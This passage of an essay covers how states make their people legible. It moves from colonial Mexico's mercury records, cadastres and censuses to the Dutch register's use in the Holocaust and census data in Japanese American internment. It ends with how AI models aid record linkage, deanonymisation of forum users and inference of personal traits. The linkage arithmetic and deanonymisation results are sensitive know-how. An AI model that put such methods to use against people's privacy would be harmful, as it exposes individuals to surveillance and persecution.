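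The Crown gradually replaced the grant holders with *corregidores*, salaried officials usually appointed for a year at a time. Garfias and Sellars call the older arrangement indirect rule and the newer one direct rule. Direct rule was much cheaper for the Crown, since even the smallest grants had paid their holders more than the best-paid corregidor earned. But the Crown now had to judge whether its officials were doing their jobs.

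In the 1550s, Mexican refiners began extracting silver with mercury. They mixed crushed ore with salt and mercury, which bound to the silver, and then heated the mixture to separate the two metals. This "patio process" made poorer ores worth mining. It used roughly one pound of mercury for each mark of silver (about 230 grams). Mexico had no large source of mercury, and from 1559 the Crown held a monopoly on supplying it.

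Royal officials could therefore estimate a district's silver output from its mercury purchases and compare the estimate with what refiners declared for tax. They could also infer from high mercury sales that nearby villages could afford more tribute, because a busy mine paid wages and bought food.

### Why better information favours direct rule

A distant ruler who receives little revenue cannot tell whether the year was bad or the tax collector was lazy. Garfias and Sellars model this problem by assuming that revenue is high only if the year is good and the collector works hard. The ruler cannot observe either one, but receives a signal about the year that is correct with probability q. The signal is no better than a coin toss when q is 0.5 and is always correct when q is 1.

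Under indirect rule, the ruler can encourage effort only by paying a bonus when revenue is high. Under direct rule, the ruler can also dismiss a collector who brings in little when the signal indicates a good year. A collector who fears dismissal will work for a smaller bonus. But a wrong signal can lead the ruler to dismiss someone who worked hard.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how accuracy changes the choice. Let the probability of a good year, p, be 0.6, and let hard work cost the collector 6 pesos' worth of effort, c. Under indirect rule the bonus has to be c/p, or 10 pesos, because the collector receives it in only six years out of ten. Now suppose that keeping the post is worth V = 5 pesos to the collector. Shirking raises the chance of dismissal by p × q, so under direct rule the necessary bonus falls to:

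bonus = c/p − qV

Each dismissal costs the ruler 12 pesos, and a hard-working collector loses the post with probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

| | Bonus in a good year | Average bonus per year | Average cost of wrongful dismissals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect rule, any q | 10 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Direct rule, q = 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Direct rule, q = 0.9 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

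If the signal is useless, the ruler does better to leave the collector alone. Direct rule becomes cheaper once q passes about 0.62. The full model adds a one-time cost of removing local elites, who may fight back, so the ruler needs a larger yearly gain before switching to direct rule. If the removal cost 20 pesos and the ruler valued next year's money at 95 percent of this year's, direct rule would have to save at least 1 peso a year, which would raise the threshold in the example to about 0.74.

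The model also explains why rulers who already have good information might pay for better information. In the example, raising q from 0.9 to 1 saves nearly 0.8 pesos a year under direct rule but nothing under indirect rule, because there the bonus does not depend on the signal. A ruler will therefore invest in information where direct rule exists or is near enough to justify the wait, so two districts that start with slightly different levels of legibility can end up far apart.

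### What happened in the mining districts

Garfias and Sellars tracked up to 144 Mexican districts by decade from the conquest to 1650, recording the share of grants in each that had passed to direct rule. They compared how this share changed in districts with and without mines, before and after the patio process arrived. The share changed similarly in both groups until the 1550s, then rose by about 15 percentage points more in the mining districts, with a standard error of four points. Allowing for differences in climate, distance from Mexico City and other conditions reduced the estimate to 13 points.

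The patio process also made mining more profitable, so the Crown may have wanted these districts for their money. To check this, Garfias and Sellars looked at cochineal, a red dye that was Mexico's most important product after silver. Its price tripled between 1580 and 1620, but the boom gave the Crown no new way to observe production. Direct rule did not spread noticeably faster in cochineal-producing districts. The estimated effects of the full price rise were between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

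This makes revenue alone a less likely explanation, but the comparison isn't perfect. Cochineal prices rose a generation later, when the Crown had already taken over many grants, and silver mattered more than cochineal to its finances. Garfias and Sellars also lacked detailed figures for silver output or profits. The Crown's monopoly also let it set the price of mercury or refuse to supply it, so some of the effect may have come from the refiners' dependence on the Crown rather than from the information it gained.

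The later history fits the prediction that direct rule encourages further investment in information. Over the next two centuries, the walking time to the nearest royal treasury fell more in mining districts than elsewhere. The published version, Garfias and Sellars's *Fiscal legibility and state development*, reports a similar pattern for post offices. Neither measure reflects only investment in information, because a government will also want a treasury near a silver mine to collect the silver, and merchants will want a post office there.

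### Maps that tie land to owners

Cadastres show intention more clearly, because rulers usually commissioned them. Chinese officials were using village land maps by the twelfth century, called fish-scale registers because the plots covered the page like scales. In 1368 the new Ming government sent students from the Imperial University to update the maps of western Zhejiang, and officials revised land records across the country in 1387.

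Each register listed the owner and dimensions of every plot and included a map of the whole village. Anyone who left out a field or understated its size would create a gap in the map or a conflict with the neighbouring plots. It was therefore harder for a Ming landowner to understate a field's size than for the headman in the earlier example to reduce his village's total, since the headman's figure contradicted nothing else on paper.

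A family might own plots in several villages, so officials could not work out its tax bill from the maps alone. They used the Yellow Registers, household lists that village elders filled in. Keeping the two records separate seems to have made the maps more accurate, because registering a plot did not lead directly to a tax demand. Registration also gave the owner a certificate that carried weight in a dispute. A modern tax office would link the two records with software, which would give it a more complete view but also give owners more reason to hide land.

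By 1580 the maps had become so inaccurate that Zhang Juzheng, the head of the government, ordered a new survey. His staff were specially trained and paid in advance, had to sign their sheets, and faced severe punishment for falsifying them. Zhang died before officials could combine the results for the whole country, but local governments used them, and later dynastic records drew on them.

State maps of landholding spread in Europe from the sixteenth century onwards, as Roger Kain and Elizabeth Baigent describe in *The Cadastral Map in the Service of the State* (1992). Some of the earliest came from Dutch water authorities, which had to divide the cost of dykes and drainage among landowners. Rulers then saw that such maps could help them tax land. The Habsburg government began a mapped survey of Lombardy around 1718, but war and opposition from landowners delayed the new tax until 1760. In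 the 1780s Emperor Joseph II had much of his realm surveyed within a few years so that he could tax noble and peasant land alike. The nobles resisted, and his successor dropped the tax in 1790.

Wanting a land survey was therefore not enough for a ruler to get one. England had a capable government but no national tax cadastre, and in the 1830s Parliament turned down a proposal to make one from the maps it needed for reforming church tithes. Where landowners dominated the institutions that had to approve a survey, they could keep the state from getting a clear record of their land.

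### Did the maps make governments more effective?

In a 2017 article, the political scientists Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya used historical cadastres to measure how capable states were when they became democratic. They found that democracies that had inherited better land records later provided public goods better. In 2018, they linked early modern cadastres to differences in taxation between European countries today.

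Persistence over centuries is striking, but it is hard to tell whether the cadastre itself was responsible. Only a state with trained surveyors, obedient local officials and some control over its nobles could complete a good cadastre. Any of these might explain better government later, even if nobody had used the maps again.

*No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) compares states' knowledge of their populations with their tax revenues. Its main measure of that knowledge is the share of ages in a census that end in 0 or 5, which is too high when people don't know their exact ages or census-takers guess. Countries with less of this rounding collected more tax between 1980 and 2010, even after allowing for other likely causes. Historians also use rounded ages to measure how well people could count, so this result may partly reflect education.

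In case studies of nineteenth-century Argentina and Chile, where the order of events is clearer, taxation developed after both states had set up a statistics office, regular censuses and a cadastre. As vom Hau and colleagues point out, these efforts were cheap. The first offices employed only a handful of people, provincial governors collected much of the information as an extra duty, and the Catholic Church already had records of births and deaths. The low cost makes it less likely that the states needed high tax revenues before they could collect this information.

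Their explanation is that information is easy to reuse. Tax officials and army recruiters can both consult the same list of landowners, and the clerks who made it can compile other lists. Argentine and Chilean elites often helped because facts about prices, production and population were useful for planning their own investments, and some of them helped build the records on which later taxes would depend.

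### Who intended the change?

Farmers who took up cereals were not trying to make tax collection easier and, if anything, had a reason not to. In the 2020 draft of the cereals study, among societies with equally productive land, those where cereals had a greater advantage over roots relied less on farming. Mayshar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that crops that are easy to seize are less rewarding to grow. Mexican refiners likewise wanted silver from poor ores, and nothing suggests that they wanted the Crown to know how much they produced.

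Rulers also helped make their subjects legible. The Crown could have learned little from the fixed ratio of mercury to silver if refiners had been able to buy mercury from anyone. Its mercury monopoly, which also raised money, let it use the ratio to estimate how much silver it could tax. States may have changed what farmers grew, too. Opie and Atkinson estimate that states lost non-grain crops at nine times the rate of societies without states. Tax officials may have discouraged these crops, but people in growing cities may also have wanted food that merchants could transport and store.

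Once wealth was easier to see, rulers deliberately used what they learned, usually to raise revenue, so most of these decisions were local choices. The Mexican case is harder to classify because the Crown was also taking power from armed rivals. That resembles capture, except that the Crown already ruled the colony and was tightening its hold. Garfias and Sellars's results clearly show power moving from the grandees, who were intermediaries, to the centre. They don't show whether ordinary people had less power afterwards, because the study did not measure how much tribute villagers paid under each system.

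This record gives little support to selection. In Opie and Atkinson's model, societies lost statehood at the same rate whether or not they depended on grain. Grain therefore helped states form but did not visibly help them last, though the data may be too sparse to reveal a difference. In Mexico, districts did not compete, and a single government decided when to change each one.

Conquest did spread cadastres in Napoleonic Europe, where French administrators started surveys in annexed territories. The Dutch survey continued after French rule ended, and the new kingdom finished it in 1832. A tool that one government introduced for its own revenue was just as useful to its successor. We would expect this from either selection or local choice, and neither requires the two governments to have shared a plan.

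## What were censuses and population registers built for, and how were they used?

Governments inherit lists of people as well as maps of land, and some have used the lists for purposes their makers never considered. The later use of a record, such as Amsterdam's population register, does not show why anyone created it, and historians disagree about why states began to count people.

### Who wanted people counted?

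In Scott's account, officials counted people because they wanted taxes, soldiers and order. In lectures in Paris in 1978, the philosopher Michel Foucault argued more broadly that eighteenth-century governments began to think of their subjects as a population with its own rates of birth, death and disease, which a government could try to manage. Governing this way required statistics, because such rates can only be measured across many people. Masi (2018), in *People count in counting people*, quotes the historian of statistics Alain Desrosières, who saw the statistics of that century as descriptions "of the state, by and for itself".

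The sociologists Emigh, Riley and Ahmed, in *Antecedents of Censuses from Medieval to Nation States* (2016), think this overstates the state's role. They trace the first censuses in Britain, the United States and Italy to long conflicts over taxes, the authority of the clergy, borders and the rights of citizens. A census also needs people who can answer its questions. Florence's officials compiled the lists of 1427, the source of Scott's figures on surnames, from households' declarations of their own property. This was much easier because many people there already kept accounts. In a second volume, on modern censuses, Emigh and colleagues argue that political elites, organised groups and census experts all influenced the results, which differed from country to country.

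The United States census, for example, has a purpose other than control. The Constitution requires a count every ten years to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. It originally counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a free person, so the first census used a distinction between free and enslaved people that everyone already knew and that politicians had bargained over. James Madison also wanted to sort people under thirty headings for occupation and industry. According to Robert C. Davis, the Senate struck this out, to Madison's disgust.

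In Britain, the House of Lords stopped a census bill in 1753 after opponents warned that a count would lead to new taxes and conscription, and the first British census wasn't held until 1801. A desire for revenue and soldiers can't by itself explain why such a capable state took nearly fifty years more to hold one. Scott's account explains why ministers kept wanting the numbers, while Emigh and colleagues better explain when ministers got them and which questions they could ask.

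Governments designed some censuses to control the people they counted. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a review of how governments have misused population data, describes censuses that the US War Department took of the Choctaw in 1830, the Creek in 1833 and the Eastern Cherokee in 1835, in connection with expelling them from their lands east of the Mississippi. In 1884, officials on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona counted the residents and gave the men numbered brass tags, with a different shape for each tribe. An officer looking for deer poachers once lined up a band and identified the culprits by their tags. But many treaties between the United States and Indian nations called for censuses, and some of these helped to divide land and annual payments fairly.

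### Why weak officials like numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules out of weakness, when outsiders do not trust their judgement. A secure elite can simply say that a project is worthwhile, but officials under attack need a method that seems to leave them no choice.

Porter's best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies then disputed the Corps's estimates, and the Corps responded with more uniform rules for calculating them. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but their training and status gave them more freedom to use their judgement.

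Porter's argument is a reason not to treat every increase in counting as a sign of a stronger state. The local choice it describes could easily recur in a benefits office, where a caseworker accused of favouritism is safer relying on a score than on an opinion. However, Porter mostly studied engineers, accountants and actuaries, and his argument does more to explain why officials prefer formulas than why they keep everyone's name and address.

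### Categories that people come to occupy

A count requires categories, and people may start to live by them. Desrosières, in *The Politics of Large Numbers* (published in French in 1993), shows how much people must agree on before they can calculate a statistic. To count the unemployed, for example, statisticians had to decide who had a job to lose. This was fairly clear for a factory worker with a regular employer but not for a labourer who found work by the day. Once a government pays benefits to the unemployed, people have a reason to describe themselves using the same category.

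The philosopher Ian Hacking called this "making up people" in a 1986 essay. He meant that a new classification creates a new way to be a person, and that people who know how others classify them may behave differently, so that officials eventually have to revise the classification. Hacking once asked whether Karl Marx had done more for class consciousness than the officials who wrote the reports Marx read, whose categories workers came to recognise as their own.

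In Rwanda, according to Seltzer and Anderson, "Hutu" and "Tutsi" were somewhat loose categories until the 1930s, when the Belgian colonial administration used its population register to help fix them. The Belgians then favoured the Tutsi on pseudoscientific racial grounds until 1959, when they switched their support to the Hutu. Officials kept the register and its identity cards through this change and through independence in 1962. In 1994, local offices were still sending the capital monthly totals and lists of people by ethnicity, and the organisers of the genocide used this information to plan and carry out killings. Seltzer and Anderson add that historians have yet to establish the register's role in detail.

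The register served governments with opposite ethnic policies, so no single plan explains its survival. The original classification was still not neutral, because colonial officials had adopted it to favour one group. Most decisions about how to classify people attract less notice. Yanow, van der Haar and Völke (2016) argue from the Dutch case that governments help create ethnic identities through everyday registration for public services, and that hardly anyone there sees the categories as a choice.

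### Measuring how much states know

Political scientists have tried to measure legibility across many countries. Lee and Zhang used errors in the ages people report to census-takers, in *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013) and again in a 2017 article. Vom Hau and colleagues used similar errors in their tax study, but looked only at ages ending in 0 or 5.

Lee and Zhang's main tool is the Myers index, which compares all ten final digits. If everyone reported accurately, each digit from 0 to 9 would account for about 10 percent of people, after an adjustment for the fact that populations usually contain more 30-year-olds than 39-year-olds. The index adds up the gaps between the actual shares and 10 percent, then halves the total:

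M = ½ × (|p₀ − 10| + |p₁ − 10| + … + |p₉ − 10|)

Here p₀ is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in 0, and so on. Suppose 19 percent of ages end in 0, 15 percent end in 5, and each of the other eight digits has 8.25 percent. The gaps from 10 percent are 9, 5 and eight times 1.75, which add up to 28. The index is half that sum, or 14, so at least 14 percent of people must have reported an age with the wrong final digit. The index would be 0 for perfect reporting and 90 if every reported age ended in the same digit.

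Lee and Zhang's 2017 article used 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012, according to Knowt's study notes, *Lee, Zhang*. It found that states whose censuses recorded ages more accurately tended to do better at collecting taxes and providing public goods. Later results from vom Hau and colleagues agree on tax. But few people have reason to hide their age, so a government could record it accurately for everyone and still know little about their income. A government could also keep detailed files on its opponents while its census was inaccurate.

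A different approach is to look at which institutions a state has. The early version of *The Lay of the Land*, by Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, used three: a reliable census, a permanent statistical agency and regular statistical yearbooks. The final version, published in 2020, added civil registers (of births, marriages and deaths) and population registers, and covered 85 states from 1789 onwards. It combined the five using a method designed for scoring exams, which estimates how informed a state is from the institutions it has, allowing for some being harder to achieve than others. The early version found, as expected, a long-run rise in this "information capacity".

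They also found that extending the right to vote was associated with higher information capacity, but greater political competition was not. A wider electorate gives officials more voters to list, and poorer voters may want schools and pensions that require records, so the result fits Emigh and colleagues' view that demand came partly from society. It fits less well with the idea that states gather information mainly to protect rulers from the public. However, the index cannot show which view is right, because it counts a population register the same way whether officials use it to pay pensions or to make arrests.

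### The Dutch register under German occupation

The Netherlands had one of the most complete population registers in the world when Germany invaded in May 1940. Municipalities had kept registers of residents since 1850, initially based on the 1849 census (Prins, 2017, *Population register data, basis for the Netherlands Population Statistics*). Clerks first used bound books, but these proved inconvenient, and by 1940 a system with one card per person had replaced them. H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, had promised in 1938 that the new system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify local administration and help social research. He also hoped to use statistics to plan and improve the population, a common idea at the time, according to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*.

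The registers already recorded religion. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) suggests this as one reason why Jews did not refuse when the occupiers told them to register. The authorities already had the information, and nobody could yet foresee what would follow.

In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who ran the occupied Netherlands, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered, of whom the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jews. Clerks in Amsterdam checked the forms against the existing register and marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J". The national inspectorate of registers, led by the civil servant Jacob Lentz, then made two copies of a separate card index of Jews. One went to the German office that later chose whom to send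 to the transit camp at Westerbork.

This took months, partly because 80,000 of the people lived in Amsterdam. The German security police did not want to wait, so they demanded lists directly from the municipalities, and did so again in 1942. The Dutch government had rejected a compulsory identity card shortly before the invasion, but under the occupation residents aged 15 and over had to carry one, which Lentz had designed to be very hard to forge. According to Tammes, the occupiers introduced this card in July 1941 and had a large "J" put on the cards of Jews in January 1942. Trains to the death camps began leaving Westerbork in July 1942.

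### How much did the register matter?

The Germans and their collaborators killed a much larger share of Jews in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. The death rates below are from Croes, and the police figures are from the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller in EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
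| Share who died | 73% | 40% | 25% |
| German police available | 4,700 | 1,800 | 7,400 |
| Share of Jews seized by, or with help from, the regular local police | 19% | 7% | about 15%* |

*Includes deaths in French-run internment camps.

The historian J. C. H. Blom considered the near-complete Dutch registration and the identity cards the most important reasons for the difference. Belgians and French people had a stronger tradition of evading the authorities, so their registers were less complete. Seltzer and Anderson agree that the register was important. They also point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they think the refugees had probably avoided registering.

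Tammes's data cast doubt on that explanation. He traced about 77,000 Jews on the list that Amsterdam compiled in 1941, of whom around 75 percent died. Everyone in his study had registered, yet those born abroad were more likely to survive. In his model, being born abroad would raise a 24.4 percent chance of survival to 33.8 percent, other things being equal. Immigrants may have understood the danger earlier, because many had already fled the Nazis.

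Croes rejects near-complete registration as an explanation for the high death rate among Jews in the Netherlands. Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, but survival was 20 percent in the province of Drenthe and 51 percent in the province of Utrecht. It was 59 percent in the town of Aalten and 19 percent in neighbouring Winterswijk. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German, but a pro-German mayor made no significant difference. Croes also found that the search for people in hiding was much more successful than historians had thought. Of at least 28,000 Jews who hid in the Netherlands, the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000. In Belgium, at most 8,240 of about 30,000 were caught.

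This shows that registration did not make death certain, but it could still have made a large difference. Comparing towns cannot reveal the register's effect if every town had the same kind. The register could have raised the death rate in both Aalten and Winterswijk, while the police and the chance of finding a hiding place explain the gap between them. Historians would need to compare a similar country under a similar occupation but with worse records, and Belgium and France differed in too many other ways.

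France had plenty of lists, and in July 1942 French police used names and addresses from French files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region. Griffioen and Zeller attribute the lower death rate in France largely to the French government, which first helped with the deportations and then, after protests, suspended large-scale arrests that September. In Belgium, violent public round-ups persuaded many Jews to hide early. The German police in the Netherlands had more freedom and relied more on deception. They temporarily exempted as many as 46,000 people from deportation, most of whom stayed at their registered addresses, then gradually withdrew the exemptions and collected these people. Griffioen and Zeller also estimate that the regular police account for about a third of the difference between the Netherlands and Belgium, because the share of Jews who fell into German hands with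 police help was 12 percentage points higher in the Netherlands.

The register probably helped most in the first year of deportations, when the Germans could send call-up orders to named people and search their homes if they did not report. About half ignored the orders. Once they had left home, their registered addresses no longer helped the police, and finding them took informers, detectives and bounty hunters. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis caught more than 8,000 Jews for money. Dutch resistance members thought the records important enough to set fire to Amsterdam's registry in March 1943, but they destroyed only a minority of the cards. The register very likely increased the number of deaths, though nobody has been able to estimate by how many.

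### Census data and Japanese Americans

A 1929 law made individual answers to the US census confidential, a protection the Dutch register lacked. *The Census Bureau and Japanese-American Relocation*, a 2018 post on the history blog Tattooed on Your Soul, reports that the FBI and military intelligence began pushing to relax the rules in 1939, and that the bureau's director, William Lane Austin, opposed them. The government forced Austin to retire after the 1940 election, and his successor, J. C. Capt, was willing to help.

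Seltzer and Anderson found most of the evidence for what happened next. The legal dates come from their document collection, *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights*, and from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Second War Powers Act*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
| 9 December 1941 | The Census Bureau publishes its first special count of people of Japanese ancestry |
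| January 1942 | It gives the army counts for small districts on the West Coast |
| 19 February 1942 | President Roosevelt authorises the army to exclude people from military areas |
| Late February 1942 | The bureau sends a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help in San Francisco |
| 27 March 1942 | The Second War Powers Act sets census confidentiality aside |
| 9 May 1942 | Roosevelt issues rules for sharing the data |
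| August 1943 | The Secret Service asks for names in the Washington area |
| 31 March 1947 | Congress repeals the exception |

The bureau also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The maps included no names, and the law at the time protected only information that identified individuals. Kenneth Prewitt, who later directed the bureau, explains in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the maps were still useful to the army because soldiers who knew which blocks to visit could find many more of the people they were looking for.

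Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning totals for areas small enough to be useful in planning an operation. In their terms, "microdata" identify individuals, while "macrodata" cover large areas and are seldom much help in the field. The distinction depends on how people are spread out as well as on the size of the area, so a law that protects only names can leave a small or concentrated group exposed.

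For decades the bureau denied that it had also released names. In 2007, Seltzer and Anderson proved that it had done so for one city. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* recounts that the bureau had no record of the request, so they searched the files of the Commerce Department, which had to approve it. The Secret Service was investigating reported threats against Roosevelt. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the bureau gave it a list of 79 people. The Honolulu Advertiser reports that the list included their addresses, ages, sex, citizenship and occupations. The researchers concluded that this was legal under the 1942 act. But people who answered the 1940 census had been promised that this kind of disclosure would not happen.

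The government removed or confined about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them US citizens. The census made the removal easier to plan, but the army did not need a list of names to carry it out. It posted orders district by district, and families had to report and register themselves. The War Department's *Final Report on the Evacuation of Japanese from Certain Military Areas* (1943) gives the Japanese population "great credit" for complying. The FBI had compiled its own lists before the war and used them to arrest community leaders within days of the attack.

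The 1940 census also counted people of Japanese ancestry in Hawaii, where they made up more than a third of the population. Although the records were similar and the attack had happened there, the authorities did not carry out a mass removal and interned fewer than 2,000 of them. The local commander had resisted mass removal, partly because the islands' economy depended on these workers.

### Old records and new decisions

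In both countries, ordinary records outlasted the reasons for collecting them. Dutch clerks did not record religion to help the Nazis, and the US Census Bureau did not count people in 1940 to remove them from their homes. Once the records existed, adapting them to a new purpose took only a few months of extra work. This supports the argument that legibility can enable a shift in power that the people who created the records did not intend.

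The persecution itself required deliberate acts. Seyss-Inquart had to order the registration, and police had to make arrests. The Dutch case clearly involved capture, since a foreign power had seized the whole state. The American case fits that term less well, because an elected government used its own records against a minority and did not need those records to stay in power.

Seltzer and Anderson studied twentieth-century cases and judge that career opportunism and professional zeal motivated the officials who adapted the records more than ideology, patriotism or fear did. They place Lentz, Capt and Dedrick in this group, while stressing that the harm the three contributed to differed greatly. These capable administrators wanted to show what their systems could do. Such people would probably be useful to a government with almost any aim, so leaders who plot can rely on many officials who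 have no part in the planning.

Abolishing registers would also cause harm. The World Bank's latest estimate, which eTrade for all reproduces, is that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021. The figure is approximate because there is no single agreed measure of legal identity. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* adds that many of these people are children whose births nobody registered. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) reports that women are more likely to lack ID, and that people often need it to get health care, open a bank account or vote.

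After the war, the Dutch authorities destroyed the cards marked "J" and removed religion from both the register and the census, but kept the register. A town hall could still find residents who were due a pension without knowing which of them were Jewish. Seltzer and Anderson call leaving out such facts the ultimate safeguard, but acknowledge that nobody can always predict which facts a future persecutor will want. Some governments, for example, have singled out people for living in cities or for being able to read.

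## What does AI let a state read that older records did not?

Leaving religion out of a register, as the Dutch did after the war, protects people only as long as nobody can deduce their religion from other records, and AI makes such deductions easier. To read a citizen, an office collects records, links those about the same person, infers facts missing from them, and acts on the result. Databases changed each of these four steps, and language models and vision models (software that interprets text and images) have changed them again.

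### Collection

A paper form has a box for each fact the office wants, and a database has a column for each. Databases made it easy to record many more facts, including by-products of other activities such as card payments and phone calls. *Learning Like a State* (Fourcade and Gordon, 2020) mentions a data broker that advertises more than 1,500 attributes for every American consumer worth marketing to. But somebody still had to choose the columns. Officials could use stored letters, case notes, recorded calls and video only by reading, listening or watching.

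States therefore collected far more data than they analysed. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls how the US National Security Agency struggled to justify its mass data collection to Congress. After spending billions of dollars, the agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Similarly, hardly anyone watches the footage from London's many cameras.

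A language model can search case notes for a fact that never had its own database field, and a vision model can search footage in the same way. The tax office in the earlier example could look for residents who have mentioned building work in a letter to any department, even though no form ever included a question about it. Officials no longer have to decide what they want to know before they collect the material. Ball concludes that all-pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. He relies mainly on interviews and examples, which are better evidence that the tools exist than that they would work accurately on a whole country's footage.

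### Linkage

Two offices often describe the same person differently. One may have Katherine Moore at an old address and the other K. Moore at a new one. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a theory of how to decide whether two such records belong together, and much linkage software still uses it. For each field, m is the chance that the records agree if they belong to the same person, and u is the chance that they agree if they belong to two different people. When a field agrees, it adds this match weight, measured in bits:

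weight = log₂(m/u)

Each bit doubles the odds that the records belong to one person. When a field disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is usually negative. The table uses rough values for the United States.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | 1 in 2 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Full birth date | 0.97 | 1 in 16,000 | +13.9 | −5.1 |
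| Postcode | 0.85 | 1 in 32,000 | +14.7 | −2.7 |

These weights must add up to about 28.3 bits to single out one person among about 330 million, because 330 million is about 2 to the power of 28.3. If all three fields agree, the total is 29.6 bits. The extra 1.3 bits give odds of about 2.5 to 1 that the records match.

Postcode, date of birth and sex can therefore identify most people when combined. Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that they were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63 percent. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) takes Sweeney's result as its starting point. The bits of information assigned to each fact are averages, and a postcode with 50,000 residents narrows the search much less than one with 500. Adding the bits together also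 assumes that the facts are independent. Students in a hall of residence share a postcode and are nearly the same age, so these facts distinguish them less well.

The method can also work when details are wrong or have changed. Suppose the person has moved, so the postcodes disagree and the total falls to 12.2 bits. A surname shared by one person in 10,000 would add about 13 bits, and a first name shared by one in 100 would add between 6 and 7. The odds of a match would then be more than 12 to 1.

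Databases made it practical to add up the evidence that two records describe the same person, across millions of pairs of records. A shared identity number makes most of that calculation unnecessary, which matters when a government merges its files, as the US government has since 2025. Language models extend linkage to records that have no fields in common, because a detail in a letter or a forum post also carries identifying information. Three independent details that each fit one person in a thousand provide about 30 bits of that information, as much as sex, birth date and postcode together.

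### Naming people from what they write

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself, could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News after names, links and other direct identifiers were removed. All of the users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The agent named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

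In a larger test, they looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 forum accounts. Their best method found 45 percent of them, with 99 percent of its answers correct. An adaptation of a technique used in the 2000s to identify anonymous Netflix customers found 0.1 percent.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. People who write more are also easier to find. The researchers split each Reddit film fan's posts into two sets and tried to match the sets to each other. With the method set so that 90 percent of its matches were correct, they matched 3 percent of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

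Such tests are hard to run on people who really are anonymous, because nobody can check the answers. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, without stating their names. The five best AI systems identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a government would not need the cooperation of a company that might refuse.

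The overall score understates how useful these systems could be to a state. When the six strongest systems were highly confident, they were right 89 to 97 percent of the time. An office could keep only the high-confidence answers and still have many names it could mostly trust. The mistakes can also harm people unconnected to the case. When the right person appeared in the search results but the system gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person about four times in five.

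Masking names gave limited protection. Wen and Li took 143 interviews whose subjects had been identified by at least one system, and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one system still identified the subject in 85 percent of them, because ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of time were enough.

Wen and Li point out that everyone in the test had publicised themselves online, so these figures are not estimates for the general population. When they tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. They used a smaller model here and cannot know how many matches it missed. A government might do better than the researchers did in either test, because it could compare an anonymous text with tax, travel and employment records that they did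 not have.

### Inference

Linkage identifies the person a record belongs to, and inference adds facts about that person that may not be in any record. Lenders have long used databases this way, predicting from past payments whether someone will repay a loan. Language models can guess a person's traits from ordinary writing, without a separate statistical model for each trait.

*SPARC* (2026) describes an early test, published in 2024 by Robin Staab and colleagues, in which AI models guessed personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles. People had labelled the profiles with eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, and the best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. According to Lermen and colleagues, Yuntao Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that a system of several AI agents extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92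 percent accuracy. Such scores can include facts that users more or less stated, so accuracy may be lower for well-hidden facts.

A voice can also reveal things that the speaker's words do not. In tests for *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), one audio model correctly identified speakers' education 58 percent of the time and their income 61 percent. When the models received only a transcript, accuracy fell below random guessing, so the useful clues were in the sound. A model that is wrong about income four times in ten would be a poor basis for deciding a benefit claim, but it might still appeal to an investigator who only wants to shorten a long list.

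Leaving religion out of a register protects people less than it did in 1945 if the government also has their messages, posts or calls. A model is much less able to infer religion from a bare list of names and addresses, although some surnames alone are a strong clue.

### From fixed categories to patterns

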